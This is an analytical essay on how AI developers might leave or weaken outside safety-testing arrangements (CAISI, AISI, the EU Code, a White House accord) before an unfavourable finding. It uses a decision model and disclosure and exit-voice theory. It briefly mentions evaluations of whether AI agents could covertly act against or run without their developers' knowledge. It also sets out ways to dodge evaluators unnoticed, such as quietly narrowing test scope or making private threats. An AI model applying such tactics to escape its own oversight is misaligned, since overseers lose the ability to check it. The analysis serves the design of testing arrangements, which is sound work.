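# AI developers leaving safety testing before an unfavourable finding: how to predict, judge and deter it

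## Safety testing arrangements and the ways a developer can leave them

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let outside bodies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do much of this work, alongside non-profits and private firms. Most of the testing is voluntary, so the developer decides whether to hand over a model, which version, and for how long. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore stop cooperating before the testers reach one.

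A safety arrangement is any agreement, code, pledge or law under which an outside body, the evaluator, examines a developer's models or safety practices. An adverse determination is an official or published finding that a model or developer fails a standard or poses a serious risk. Pre-emptive exit means leaving an arrangement, formally or in effect, because the developer expects an adverse determination that nobody has yet made. Cases are hard to prove because the definition includes a motive. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly proved one at a frontier developer, although some events looked like one.

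### From access to report

At a minimum, an evaluator can use the finished model much as a customer would, and it often gets more access than that. CAISI, the test centre inside the US Commerce Department, announced in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators need these versions to measure what a model can do, because a model on public sale will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, and the refusal hides whether it could have helped. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators need them in place so they can try to get round them.

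In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements giving wider access to four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may, as each evaluation requires, examine checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer on such terms, with access to some internal systems and staff.

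What the evaluator does next depends on what it is testing for. CAISI focuses mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In a cybersecurity test, a tester might have a model attack a deliberately vulnerable computer system and record how far it gets. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is to assess whether a model could covertly work against its developer and, if so, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Shared testing is an arrangement in which several developers submit models to a common evaluator or test one another's models.

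The evaluator then reports its findings, usually to the developer and sometimes to officials or the public. It can rarely stop a release itself, so the developer usually decides whether to postpone the launch, retrain the model, add safeguards, or go ahead regardless. Governments can also intervene, using powers outside any testing agreement. In June 2026 the White House sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and the company took its most advanced models offline for all customers, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* recounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the directive as a requirement to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Neither account links the directive to an outside test. Still, any developer could see from it what a government may do once it believes a model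 is dangerous, which makes handing over evidence of danger riskier.

### What binds a developer in late 2026

Anyone who relies on a testing arrangement needs to know what obliges the developer to take part and what the exit terms are. Exit terms are the clauses that govern how a party may leave and what it still owes afterwards. A surviving obligation is a duty that continues after a party has left, such as a duty to answer questions about a model already under test.

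Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) after the first international AI safety summit, held in 2023. It tests the most advanced models for capabilities and risk of misuse, typically before release. No British statute requires developers to submit models for testing, so none regulates a decision to stop. Microsoft joined the companies with a testing agreement in May 2026 (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*).

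AISI's access depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as events in September 2026 showed, of a foreign government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. The companies had launched these models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried the news and added that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters. On these accounts, the interruption lasted under three weeks, with no report of a developer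 giving notice or formally withdrawing.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. A memorandum of understanding normally states an intention to cooperate that no court would enforce. NIST's announcement contains nothing on how a company could leave.

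The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and at about the same time it renegotiated its two older agreements. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that those two partnerships were ongoing and reflected "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier lab now took part, though Meta is not among the five it counts. According to the same article, the centre has no permanent legal standing. Congress has not written it into law, so a later administration could close it even if no developer had left.

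Since then the centre has weakened. An Associated Press report of November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre has no permanent director, its budget is $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's), and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A developer has less to fear from an evaluator that publishes nothing, so it has less reason to leave, but the public also gains less if it stays.

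President Trump added a separate process on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3, agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under a further clause, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

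The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different complaint about the process, that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. The term "covered frontier model" has no public definition. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed in August that the detailed framework was finished, but did not disclose its contents. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it had reached with the non-profit Protect Democracy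 Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. If the framework contains exit terms, outsiders cannot check them.

The process may not be fully voluntary in practice. Before any framework existed, OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request and sent the government a list of proposed early customers for approval. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* places the episode two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, which OpenAI almost certainly knew about. No law required OpenAI to agree, but refusing would have carried a risk that nobody could estimate.

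The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice differs because it is backed by a binding law. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories with the most powerful models commit, with some exceptions, to have independent outside evaluators test those models. In return, they get a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act, and a signatory that quit would be too. A legal backstop is a binding duty that applies to a developer whether or not it takes part in the voluntary arrangement. Of the five arrangements current in late 2026, only the Code clearly has one.

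The newest of the five is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text. Each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method. A signatory unhappy with its auditor could presumably look for another without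 breaking the Accord.

On 3 December, after a meeting with the signatories, the White House announced that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to hold the first board-committee review by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). As CNA reports it, the announcement sets no consequence for missing a date or leaving the accord.

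A firmer American rule may follow. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up on 4 October, has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. It has already declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, noted that its statement specified neither an enforcement mechanism nor a penalty. A week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering. Even a firm reporting duty would not require developers to submit unreleased models for evaluation, because it would cover only incidents that had already happened.

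### Five forms of exit

Formal withdrawal, in which the developer gives notice and the agreement ends, is the plainest way to leave. A company might, for example, write to the Commerce Department to end its memorandum a month before an evaluation is due to finish. No frontier developer is publicly known to have withdrawn this way from AISI, the American centre or the Accord. That is not very reassuring, since developers can achieve much the same in other ways that attract less attention.

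In non-submission, the developer remains a party to the testing agreement but does not hand over a particular model. An example is the models that AISI was reportedly not to receive in September 2026, which Kelly counted as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The reported cause this time was a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. On that evidence, it was non-submission but not pre-emptive exit. However, a company afraid of a test would also welcome an official request not to take it, and the two cases look alike from outside. The episode therefore provides little basis for the exit inference, which is what outsiders conclude about a developer from the fact that it left.

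A developer can also keep submitting models but narrow what the evaluator may test. If its internal tests show that a model is alarmingly good at breaking into networks, it can supply only the version with safeguards switched on. The evaluator can then report on the safeguards but will learn much less about the underlying ability. The developer can also limit the time for testing. The 30 days in the executive order are a maximum, and unless the unpublished framework sets a minimum, a developer could offer three days and remain a participant in good standing. Narrowing the tests is probably the hardest form of leaving to spot, because the evaluator still produces a report.

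A developer can also act earlier, by getting a rule rewritten before it applies. Such lobbying is pre-emptive exit only when the developer seeks the change because it expects a particular model to fail. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by a lobbying firm, reports that a May 2026 draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model, that some industry officials pushed for 14, and that the signed order allows 30. Companies often lobby over rules for ordinary commercial reasons, and nothing in BGR's account connects the shorter period to a bad result that anyone expected. The companies also had no licensing regime to escape at that stage, since both the draft and the final text excluded one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

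Finally, a developer can move the release to another jurisdiction. A company that expected a damaging evaluation in Europe might launch in the United States first and postpone or cancel the European release. This helps only where the duty to test depends on where the model is sold, as it does under the EU's AI Act. An institute like AISI tests by agreement, so a developer can decline its tests without moving the release.

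All five ways of leaving differ from never joining. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting of 29 September but did not sign the Accord. Microsoft had signed testing agreements with the American and British institutes four months earlier, so its absence from the Accord is weak evidence that it is unwilling to be tested. Companies may stay out because they dislike the terms or do not build frontier models. But a company that leaves had already accepted the terms, and others can compare the date it left with the progress of a test.

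### Who learns of trouble first

That comparison matters because the parties receive information at different times. The sequence below is simplified, and real tests often overlap with further training.

| Stage | What happens | Who knows of a problem | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | The developer tests its own model during and after training | The developer alone | Withhold the model, or seek softer rules |
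| Submission | The evaluator receives access within an agreed scope | The developer, if its own tests found the problem | Narrow the scope or the time |
| Interim results | The evaluator sees the first failures and raises them with the developer | Developer and evaluator | Fix the problem, dispute the method, or end access |
| Final report | The evaluator completes its findings and passes them on | Developer and evaluator, and officials in government testing | Contest the findings or resist publication |
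| Publication | The evaluator or the government releases the findings | Everyone | Respond, and decide whether to submit the next model |

A developer can learn of an unfavourable finding before the public does, partly through its own testing and partly because evaluators share what they find. AI companies already run evaluations and stage attacks on their own models, as Business Standard notes, and they do so with full access and no deadline set by an outsider. The American institute planned from the start to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST. This feedback is much of the point of testing, because it lets the developer repair a model before release. Some arrangements formalise this with a cure period, which is time to fix a problem before anyone publishes a finding or acts on it. However, a developer that has early warning of a finding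 can also use that time to leave the arrangement.

A developer does not always know about a problem before its evaluators do. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they look where the company did not, and OpenAI, in a statement quoted by IT Pro, gave the discovery of failures it "may not have anticipated" as a reason for opening its systems. A developer may also know quite precisely how well its model breaks into computers and still be unable to predict whether the NSA will designate it, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and the threshold has no public definition. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", according to the order in the Federal Register. This uncertainty removes some of the early warning a developer would need to leave before an unfavourable finding, though a cautious company might respond by never joining.

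## Working out when a developer gains by leaving

Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its new model will do badly with an outside evaluator. If the developer stays in the arrangement, it risks an adverse determination. If it leaves, it gives up whatever taking part was worth, and outsiders may conclude that it has something to hide. Comparing these costs takes five quantities:

- *p* is the developer's own estimate of the probability of an adverse determination if it stays.
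- *L* is what the developer loses if the evaluator publishes one.
- *S* is what the developer forfeits by leaving.
- *v* is the chance that outsiders notice the exit.
- *m* is the probability that outsiders, once they notice, assign to a hidden bad result.

Staying costs the developer *pL* on average. If a published failure would cost it $100 million and it puts the chance of failing at 30%, its expected loss is $30 million. Leaving costs *S* for certain, and there is a further cost if outsiders notice, because they will treat the developer partly as though it had failed. The simplest assumption is that they react in proportion to their suspicion, so customers who are 60% sure of a hidden bad result do 60% of the damage that a published one would. That damage is *mL*, and the developer suffers it with probability *v*. It therefore gains by leaving when

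*pL* > *vmL* + *S*

Dividing by *L* shows that the developer leaves when *p* is greater than *vm* + *S*/*L*. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, would be 60% suspicious if they did, and the developer forfeits $10 million by leaving. With *L* still at $100 million, the threshold is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A developer that puts its chance of failing at 30% stays, while one that puts it at 90% leaves, because staying would cost it $90 million on average and leaving only $40 million.

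### What the quantities consist of for an AI developer

The developer bases its estimate *p* on its internal tests and updates it as the evaluator reports early results. The estimate also depends on how well the developer knows the standard. A secret threshold, like the one the NSA applies, pushes estimates towards the middle, because developers can't be sure that an alarming model will fail or that a fairly harmless one will pass. This uncertainty may persuade the developer of an alarming model to stay. But where the developer loses little by leaving, the rule might favour leaving at a *p* as low as 0.1, so the developer of a fairly harmless model may leave because it can't rule out a 20% chance of failure.

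The loss *L* has a public part and an official part. The public part includes lost customers, a lower valuation and a document that plaintiffs could cite in a lawsuit. The official part comes from whatever a government does once it knows of the danger, such as delaying a release, and does not depend on publication. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the president's executive order. That reduced the public part of *L* for any developer whose model CAISI was testing. In the same article, analysts suggest that companies may worry about national-security officials judging a model risky and slowing its deployment, so the official part may have grown.

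A contract can change the public part too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options from disclosing nothing about a review to publishing detailed or continuing reports. Secrecy lowers *L*, which may make developers more willing to host assessors. But outsiders then cannot judge the scope or quality of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to deal with serious concerns.

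*L* should also exclude damage that would have happened anyway. If users can easily talk a model into helping with a cyberattack, researchers or criminals may well discover this within weeks of its release, in which case leaving only delays the bad news. If there is a 40% chance that the weakness will come out anyway, leaving protects the developer from only about 60% of the loss. If it does come out, the developer may look worse for having avoided the test.

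A developer that leaves forfeits *S*, which includes the evaluator's feedback, the credibility that outside testing gives to its safety claims, and the goodwill of officials. *S* also includes the business of any customers who insist on independent testing and any deposit the developer would lose by leaving. Companies do seem to value taking part. According to Hindustan Times, companies including OpenAI talked to administration officials about CAISI's importance and about preserving its power, although they may simply have preferred CAISI to the security agencies that might replace it.

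Benefits that go only to developers that pass, such as a certificate or a favourable published report, do little to retain a developer that expects to fail. If a certificate is worth $50 million, a developer with a 90% chance of failing gives up only $5 million of expected value by leaving. The prospect of failing does less to reduce the value of benefits that every participant receives regardless of its result, such as early technical feedback.

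*S* can also be negative. Testing takes engineers' time, may delay a launch and gives more people access to a valuable model. In September 2026 it also had a political drawback, because giving AISI the newest American models would have meant ignoring a White House request. While the request stood, even a developer certain of passing had a good reason to hold a model back.

The chance of detection, *v*, depends on what outsiders already know. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a committee of British MPs had found in 2024 that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, could not get access to some developers' models before release. The MPs called on the next government to name any developers that had refused access, which they considered a breach of the agreement reached at the 2023 summit. The public therefore learned that some developers might be refusing, but not which ones, and this protects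 a single company almost as well as going unnoticed. In 2026 American officials made detection harder when they told CAISI to remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. The press had already covered those agreements, but outsiders are less likely to notice a company leaving if they were never told it had joined.

The suspicion *m* depends on how many other explanations fit. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the company's reason, that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations." AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing access in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which might otherwise have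 counted against Anthropic. Here *v* was close to 1, since a public official had confirmed that AISI lacked access and reporters had written about it. But *m* was probably low, because the White House request offered a reason unrelated to any test result. That explanation came from anonymous sources, and neither company confirmed it when Kelly asked. The administration reportedly reversed the request in October, so a developer that withheld a model from AISI in December 2026 could not have relied on this explanation and would presumably have met more suspicion.

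### How innocent exits protect evasive ones

Outsiders cannot observe a developer's motive, but they can estimate *m* if they know roughly how many developers leave for each reason. Suppose an arrangement has 100 developers, of which 80 would pass and 20 would fail, know it, and leave. If 8 of the others also leave, for reasons such as cost or a dispute over security, then 20 of the 28 that left were avoiding a bad result, and *m* is 20/28, or about 0.71. If 40 of the others leave, *m* is 20/60, or about 0.33, which is not much higher than the 20% chance of failure that outsiders would assign to a developer picked at random.

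The table shows how large *S* must be to keep a developer in testing in each case, and what happens if outsiders notice only half of all exits.

| Innocent exits | Chance of being noticed (*v*) | *vm* | *S* needed if the developer is certain to fail | *S* needed if it has a 50% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 29% of *L* | None |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 64% of *L* | 14% of *L* |
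| 40 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% of *L* | 17% of *L* |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 83% of *L* | 33% of *L* |

Halving the chance of detection weakens deterrence about as much as increasing the number of innocent exits from 8 to 40. Making exits public could therefore help about as much as removing most of the innocent reasons to leave, and is probably easier.

The table assumes that outsiders are equally likely to notice both kinds of exit. But a developer with an innocent reason may well announce and explain its decision, while one that is avoiding a finding will try to leave quietly. Suppose outsiders notice all 8 innocent exits but only 5 of the 20 evasive ones. Of the 13 exits they know about, 5 were evasive, so *m* falls to 0.38. An evasive developer also has only a 25% chance of being noticed, which brings *vm* down to about 0.10. Retaining a developer that is certain to fail would now take an *S* of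 about 90% of *L*. The 5 evasive developers that were noticed also benefit from the other 15 going unnoticed, because most of the exits that outsiders can see are now innocent.

Suspicion also affects developers with nothing to hide, because outsiders cannot tell them apart from the rest. The same arrangement can therefore settle at a high or a low level of suspicion. Suppose outsiders notice every exit, and the 20 developers that would fail would each forfeit only 0.1*L* by leaving. Of the 80 that would pass, 8 would save 0.8*L* by leaving, 32 would save 0.5*L* and 40 would save nothing. If outsiders initially assume that 71% of developers that leave would have failed, a developer that would have passed loses 0.71*L* in reputation by leaving, so only the 8 that save the most do so. Together with the 20 that would fail, they make 28 exits, and the assumption is correct because 20 is about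 71% of 28. If outsiders initially assume 33% instead, the group of 32 leaves as well, and the 20 that would fail do make up 33% of the 60 exits.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the same developers under the same contract could end up in either position. Once developers are used to leaving for convenience, outsiders can learn little about a developer from its exit, and they can't easily become more suspicious without being unfair to most of those that leave.

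### The unravelling argument

A developer that would pass can escape suspicion by proving it. Economists concluded in the early 1980s that when every seller can prove its quality, none can hide poor quality by staying silent.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. If the seller claims "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have made more money by saying "at least seven".

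The general argument applies to any group of sellers who make the same vague statement. Buyers cannot tell these sellers apart, so they will pay a price between the value of the worst product in the group and the value of the best. The seller with the best product would earn more by revealing its exact quality, and does so. That lowers the average quality of the remaining group, which gives the next-best seller the same reason to disclose. The process continues until only the worst seller is left, with nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a matching result in a model of a salesman, in which buyers expect any product information he withholds to be unfavourable.

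If the argument applied fully to safety testing and outsiders noticed every exit, no developer would gain by leaving unless *S* was negative. In the 100-developer example, the 8 innocent developers that left would each publish proof that their models pass. Only the 20 failing developers would remain silent, so *m* would rise to 1. A developer would then lose *L* + *S* by leaving and at most *L* by staying. A law requiring disclosure would add nothing, because Grossman's result implies that sellers reveal everything voluntarily once lying is banned.

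The result depends on some demanding assumptions. Buyers must know that the seller is informed, and disclosing and checking the information must involve almost no expense, effort or harm. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A developer's assurance that its model is safe resembles the doctor's claim. An independent evaluator's score for a named version of the model on a named test is closer to the diamond's weight, but a developer that has left the arrangement may no longer have an evaluator to vouch for it. Disclosing a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could also help attackers, so even a developer with a good result may have reason to withhold part of it.

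For products whose quality is hard to describe or check, Grossman proposes a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A seller who offers less than a full warranty then arouses the same suspicion as one who stays silent. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate the victims of specified incidents. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The chance that somebody misuses an AI model also depends on who gets hold of it, so a careful developer with many customers might refuse a full warranty for reasons unrelated to safety.

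### When outsiders cannot tell whether there was bad news

Company managers often withhold information that investors want, which they would not do if unravelling were complete. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why they withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move a company's share price without changing its future earnings. In one of his explanations, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none usually cannot prove it. Investors therefore cannot assume the worst about every silent manager, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

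Even a small amount of this uncertainty can protect many developers. Suppose that 100 developers have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Evaluators have tested 99 of them, and outsiders do not know which one is untested. Outsiders credit any silent developer with the average score of the silent group. If every tested developer published its score, outsiders would credit the one silent developer with 50. A tested developer with a score of 20 would then do better by staying silent, as would others with low scores. As more of them stay silent, the group's average falls until it settles at about 9. The nine tested developers with the lowest scores are then silent, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from the untested one. With ten untested developers, the average settles at about 24, and roughly 22 tested developers stay silent.

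A developer that leaves a testing arrangement can benefit from the same uncertainty. Outsiders may not know whether it had finished its internal tests, or whether it could tell where the evaluator would set its threshold. When an evaluator regularly publishes results, a missing one is conspicuous, which raises both *v* and *m*. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot distinguish tested developers from untested ones and can infer little from a missing result. The order to CAISI to stop publishing therefore reduced what a developer stood to lose by leaving as well as by staying.

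One of the contract terms in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would remove much of the uncertainty. The developer could block publication of the findings, but the purpose and dates of the engagement would still have to be public. A developer that blocked publication could not claim that there had been nothing to report, because the assessment would be public knowledge. The paper also warns that outsiders learn nothing about the findings if only the existence of a review is disclosed. That is true if every developer discloses only this much, but if most publish their findings in full, outsiders can reasonably suspect one that gives only the dates. How strongly they should suspect it depends on how often developers block reports for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

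### Whether people are suspicious enough

The argument so far depends on outsiders drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a two-player laboratory game. The sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it to the receiver or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one.

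If both players reason perfectly, the game unravels and senders reveal every number above 1. The average secret number is 3, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 should reveal it. Silence then means the number is 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a sender with a 3 should reveal it too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 also does better by revealing it. A receiver who follows this reasoning should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent.

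Senders instead disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs, and found that how much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond. These expectations were accurate on average, so senders withheld information because they had correctly judged that they could get away with it.

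In the decision rule, *m* is how suspicious outsiders actually are, which may be less than the evidence justifies. With 8 innocent exits, outsiders should be 71% suspicious. If they are only 40% suspicious and notice every exit, the *S* needed to retain a developer that is certain to fail rises from 29% of *L* to 60%. A large AI company employs people to predict how investors, customers and officials will react, so it is likely to notice if they are too trusting.

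Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism in receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies rarely get such feedback, because they would have to learn repeatedly what the missing tests would have shown, and in most cases nobody runs those tests. Some customers may still be more sceptical than the people in the experiment. A bank or a defence ministry can employ specialists to ask why a model has no outside evaluation, and can refuse to buy it without one. If buyers like these account for most of a developer's revenue, the developer would probably face more suspicion than Jin and colleagues found.

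### Limits of the rule

The rule treats the developer as a single actor, but people inside a company may disagree about every quantity in it. The safety staff may believe that a model has a 90% chance of failing while the executives who deal with the evaluator put the chance at 30%, so the company may stay when it would have gained by leaving. Or the executives may care mostly about the next funding round and leave their successors to deal with the damage to the company's reputation. Employees who object to the withdrawal might also tell a journalist, which would make *v* higher than the company expected.

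The rule also covers only one decision about one model, whereas frontier developers release several models a year. Leaving once may make outsiders suspicious of all a developer's later models, so the developer could lose far more than *vmL*. Grossman deliberately left out long-term dealings to give sellers the strongest possible reason to conceal, which suggests that repeated dealings should usually favour disclosure. But publishing one good result makes any later silence more noticeable, so a cautious company might decide never to start publishing.

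A developer can also stay and narrow the scope of the test. This can reduce *p* while keeping most of the benefits of taking part, and outsiders will probably not notice. By the rule's reasoning, the developer will often lose less this way than by leaving. An arrangement that makes formal withdrawal less attractive without controlling the scope of testing may therefore just push developers towards weaker tests.

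The assumption that damage rises in proportion to suspicion is also a simplification. A regulator that needs proof before it can act may do nothing at 70% suspicion, while a nervous customer may cancel its contract at 20%. More importantly, nobody has measured any of the five quantities for an AI developer, and the events of 2026 give at best a rough idea of whether *v* or *m* was high or low. The data on who leaves before a bad result come from other industries. The designer of a testing arrangement can still use the rule to compare two versions of a contract, for example to see that publishing every exit raises *v*. But without figures for *L* and *S*, nobody can use the rule to predict whether a particular developer will stay.

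## What makes a threat to leave cheap and believable

A developer can benefit from being free to leave a testing arrangement even if it never leaves. Suppose an evaluator sends a developer a draft report that calls its safeguards weak. An executive replies that the company is reconsidering its outside testing, and hopes the two sides can agree on the wording. If the evaluator then cuts the report's harshest paragraph, the developer has avoided part of an unfavourable finding without leaving, so outsiders see no departure that might make them suspicious.

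### Why threatening costs so little

A developer that only threatens to leave keeps the benefits of taking part and arouses no suspicion, as long as the threat stays private. It usually will, because exposing it would fall to the evaluator and would probably end the relationship the evaluator was trying to keep. The developer can also hint at leaving without saying anything the evaluator could quote as a threat. An executive might mention a tight launch schedule or how much staff time the testing takes, then deny that it was a threat if the evaluator objects. If the exit terms require neither notice nor a reason, the developer could carry out the threat the same day.

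In early 2026 the non-profit METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any participant could "exit silently" until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding. The report names four participants, and readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

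METR does not mention any company making a threat, and perhaps none needed to. It says its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, which influenced its offer of silent exit and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Careful authors cut weak claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions.

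### How a right to leave strengthens a complaint

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two active responses to discontent with an organisation. Members can stay and complain (voice) or take their business elsewhere (exit). His dictionary entry *Exit and voice* (2008) adds that people can combine the two. In the 1970 book that introduced the terms, he argued that complaints work better when backed by a threat of exit, even one that both sides understand but nobody states.

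Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, modelled this idea as a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for instance by raising a tax. The citizen can leave, put up with the loss, or complain. If the citizen complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen must then leave or put up with the loss.

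In an invented example, complaining lowers the citizen's payoff by 0.2, leaving is worth 0.5, putting up with the loss is worth 0, and the government gains 3 if the citizen stays. A citizen whose complaint failed would leave, because 0.5 is better than 0. The government would then keep the 1 it took from the citizen but lose the 3, so it responds to a complaint by returning the 1. The citizen can foresee this, and so complains and ends up with 0.8 (1 minus 0.2).

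Clark and colleagues conclude that the government gives way only when the citizen has a credible threat to leave and the government depends on the citizen. If leaving were worth −0.5, the citizen would stay even after a failed complaint, so the government could safely ignore the complaint and the citizen would not bother to make one. If the government gained only 0.5 from the citizen's presence, it would keep the tax and accept the departure, so the citizen would leave at once. If leaving were worth 0.9, the citizen would leave without complaining, because even a successful complaint would bring only 0.8.

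In safety testing, the developer is in the citizen's position and the evaluator is in the government's. The developer's threat to leave is credible when the developer would do better outside testing, which is the condition in the decision rule for leaving. An evaluator can make the threat more credible by sharing bad early results, and it knows this because the results came from it.

A developer's threat to leave is also more believable if it can find another evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. OpenAI signed up four outside evaluators in November 2026, so it could have lost one and still had three. An evaluator cannot replace OpenAI as easily, because only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models.

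Clark and colleagues also warn that power is hard to infer from what people visibly do. An evaluator that expects a developer's complaint to succeed might leave the offending passage out of its first draft. Outsiders would then see no complaint and no concession, just as they would if the evaluator were fully independent.

Evaluators would still face pressure if developers lost the right to leave. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that power does not come only from being able to leave easily, and that people with limited ways to leave may be more inclined to complain together. Developers required by law to accept testing could lobby against the evaluator or attack its methods together.

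### The evaluator's choice

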